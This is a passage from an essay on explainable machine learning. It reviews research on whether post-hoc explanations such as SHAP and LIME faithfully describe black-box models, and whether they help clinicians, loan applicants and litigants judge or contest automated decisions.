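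By this standard, a single SHAP explanation of a decision tree is uninformative if the tree can be arbitrarily deep. A single counterfactual is uninformative if we know only that the model's output has no sudden jumps or kinks. In both cases, models that behave very differently elsewhere can give the same output and the same explanation for this applicant. The explanations become informative if the tree is known to be shallow, if the model's output can change only slowly as its inputs change, or if the provider guarantees that the explanation holds for a whole region of similar applicants.

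These are worst-case results, and a real lender's model probably behaves better than that, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation. Günther and colleagues conclude that without extra information about how a complex model behaves, people learn nothing tangible about it from current explanation methods.

Their 2026 paper on explanation cards shows what the extra information might look like. A bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would have needed $14,000. She plans to save for two years, which assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her application. Either assumption can fail if the bank's model is a random forest, so the bank would have to state the limits of its advice on a card. One sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, recommends saving at least 100 marks and warns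 that this works only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

The card is honest and useful, but the model behind it is a single decision tree. For complex models, the advice may hold only in tiny regions, and a card would then mainly show that the explanation is worthless.

### Turning explanations back into predictors

The best recent evidence for post-hoc explanation comes from Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

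They trained four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 real data sets, randomly splitting each data set into training and test cases 20 times. They then applied four explanation methods. For SHAP, they calculated the SHAP values for many training cases. For each input, they sorted these cases into 20 groups by the size of the input and averaged its SHAP values in each group, which gave one curve per input. To predict a new case, they found the point on each curve that matched the case's input and added up the results. They treated LIME similarly, after converting its weights into contributions.

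The other two methods produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows what the average prediction would be at each value of one input if everybody had that value. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the prediction as the input changes, each measured on people whose real values are close to the value being changed.

Selbæk and Hammer did not fit anything to improve the rebuilt predictors except an overall level, so any success comes from the explanations. They measured how well each predictor reproduced the black box with R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that it captures. They also measured AUC on the actual outcomes, which is possible for the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes:

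| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, average of four kinds | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

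As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong input values. SHAP's R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, which is worse than always predicting the average, so the intact explanations do contain information about the models. LIME's score is low partly because the method shrinks its weights. When they allowed each curve to be stretched, LIME's R² rose to 0.762, compared with 0.823 for SHAP.

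They interpret the results as some evidence against Rudin's position. The additive model's AUC is 0.017 lower than the black box's, and the SHAP explanations carry nearly as much information about the outcomes as the additive model does. On this view, a hospital could keep the more accurate black box and lose little of the information an interpretable model would have provided. They add that their measure doesn't cover auditing or people's ability to contest decisions, so it can't settle the debate.

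The numbers seem sound, but they also support the opposite conclusion. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the black box and the explanations to interactions, which no set of single-input curves can convey. The black box's extra accuracy therefore comes from the part of the model the explanations leave out. A hospital that adopts the black box for that 0.017 can't use these explanations to check it. If the hospital is satisfied with the curves as an account of the decisions, it could instead use an additive model, whose curves are exact and slightly more accurate than the ones rebuilt from SHAP.

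Individual explanations can also be wrong even when the AUC is good. Adding up the partial dependence curves for the lender's 1,000 applicants gives risks of 0.095 for people with neither problem, 0.245 for people with one and 0.395 for people with both. The model itself gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. The summed curves rank everybody in the same order as the model, so their AUC is the same, but they understate the refused applicant's risk by more than ten percentage points.

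The rebuilt predictors also combine explanations of many cases, whereas a refused applicant gets only one. The study's additive model has no terms for pairs of inputs. Models with such terms, like the EBM, can capture some of the interactions and still show them to the reader, so the study probably overstates how much accuracy an interpretable model must lose.

### Correlated inputs

The best explanation method depended on whether the inputs were correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of a model. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five artificial data sets with independent inputs, by an average of 0.005 in R². On the real data, where inputs are nearly always correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13 data sets, by an average of 0.096.

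Correlation between inputs causes trouble because it makes a partial dependence curve rely on unrealistic cases. To find the effect of a 30-year job history, the program gives everyone that history, including applicants aged 22. The black box wasn't trained on such people, so its predictions for them may be meaningless. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, allowing the curves to be stretched improved the fit to neural networks by 59 percent but the fit to random forests by only about 4 percent. Selbæk and Hammer suspect this is because a forest's predictions stay within the range of its training data while a neural network's can go far outside it, although they didn't test this.

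They also left out one real data set, on which one model's partial dependence curves did far worse than guessing the average. They point out that this removes a real example of the failure their theory predicts. The 0.702 therefore makes partial dependence look somewhat better than it should.

The study also gives reason to doubt how researchers grade explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether existing quality measures gave them worse scores. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs usually scored the damaged version better, so a short list of reasons may look better than a long one even when it is less accurate. A third measure, infidelity, rated shuffled explanations better than intact ones about two-thirds of the time.

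### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them, and the model used either two inputs or eight.

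People who saw the workings of the two-input model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. Participants who saw the workings were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This problem affects interpretable models as much as post-hoc explanations, since the participants saw the model's own workings. However, they weren't experts in apartment prices, and nobody asked them to audit the model the way the doctors audited the pneumonia rules.

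Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

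The clearest medical test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomized study by Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers showed 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest x-rays.

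| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with heat maps | 63.9% |

The heat maps should have helped most with the biased models, because they could reveal that a prediction relied on something irrelevant. They recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were reading case descriptions and had little time with each model. Longer experience might help, but doctors in a busy hospital don't have much time either.

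Reviews of many experiments show similar results. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with AI advice and explanations than with no AI, but not detectably better than with the advice alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations did not significantly change this result.

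*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, 2025) examines trust instead of performance, and finds a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. More trust is good only if the models deserve it, and the JAMA study shows that trusting biased models can do harm.

### An unfavourable ruling, explained

Unlike clinicians, people affected by a decision usually want to know whether to accept it. According to UCD Smurfit School's 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers there and at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

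On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for people who learned how it had reached the recommendation.

The researchers present this as a way for courts to increase trust and make their decisions seem more legitimate. Fewer appeals would save everybody time and money if the rulings are right. But the groups apparently differed only in what they were told, not in whether the ruling was correct, so the experiment can't show whether people gave up hopeless appeals or good ones. An explanation that helps people contest decisions should make appeals less likely after a correct ruling and more likely after a mistaken one.

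The general explanation also lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the one about the recommendation, even though knowing how an AI system works in general gives someone little reason to think it got their own case right. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, so a false but courteous explanation might build trust just as well as a true one. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* also discusses how faithful explanations to the parties in a case need to be. It distinguishes correcting errors from respecting people's dignity as reasons for letting them contest a decision. A plausible explanation that hides the real reason might make people feel respected, but it can't correct an error, and deceiving people isn't respectful.

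These rulings were imaginary, and people who actually lose a case may behave differently. Participants given an explanation still leaned towards appealing, since 4 is the middle of the scale. The outcome may also matter more than how much people are told. The psychologist Pfeuffer and her co-workers ran an online experiment with 929 participants, in which an AI system allocated resources with low, balanced or high transparency. Getting a favourable result was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness.

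The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI assistance in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases it helped to decide. Evaluations look instead at the staff who operate the systems.

### What someone needs in order to contest a decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from seeking what researchers call recourse. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender was right and wants to know what to change, while one who contests the decision believes the lender was wrong about her. The explanation "You would have got the loan if your debt had not been high" helps with recourse, but it doesn't help an applicant who would have repaid the loan despite her debt.

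LIME and counterfactuals can give such an applicant reason to suspect the model. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, something is probably wrong with the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the error may lie in how the model treats slightly different applicants rather than her, so the lender can admit the flaw and still maintain that it was right to refuse her.

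They identify three kinds of evidence, none of them an explanation in the usual sense, that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. The first is a wrong input, like the miscalculated income that shut Jason out of viewings in the Dutch housing case. The second is that equally good models disagree about the person, which is likely when the Rashomon set is large. The third is a relevant fact the model didn't consider, such as an inheritance large enough to repay the loan.

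*Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of 168 litigated cases, reports that challengers' success was strongly associated with access to evidence and not with the quality of the explanation. Challengers without such access tended to lose on procedural grounds, before anyone examined whether the decision was right. Cases that reach court are unusual, and the study acknowledges that this may explain part of the association. It recommends letting people check their data, compare their treatment with that of similar applicants, and test whether changing the inputs would have changed the result.

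A black box's owner could provide all of this without publishing the model. If the lender had wrongly recorded high debt, it could correct the entry, rerun its network and find a risk of 0.20. So the kind of post-hoc counterfactual that the Court of Justice said might be enough in CK's case can be good evidence if the applicant also sees her data and someone independent can repeat the calculation.

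The interpretable model has a clearer advantage when the data are right and the rule is wrong. The pneumonia patients with asthma had no errors in their records to correct, and a counterfactual explanation would have accurately stated that the model would have rated their risk higher without asthma. A doctor could see the mistake in the model's rules or curves. Similarly, a refused applicant can use the lender's four-cell table to argue that multiplying the risk by five for two common problems is unreasonable. She can't do that with a letter that attributes the refusal equally to the two problems.
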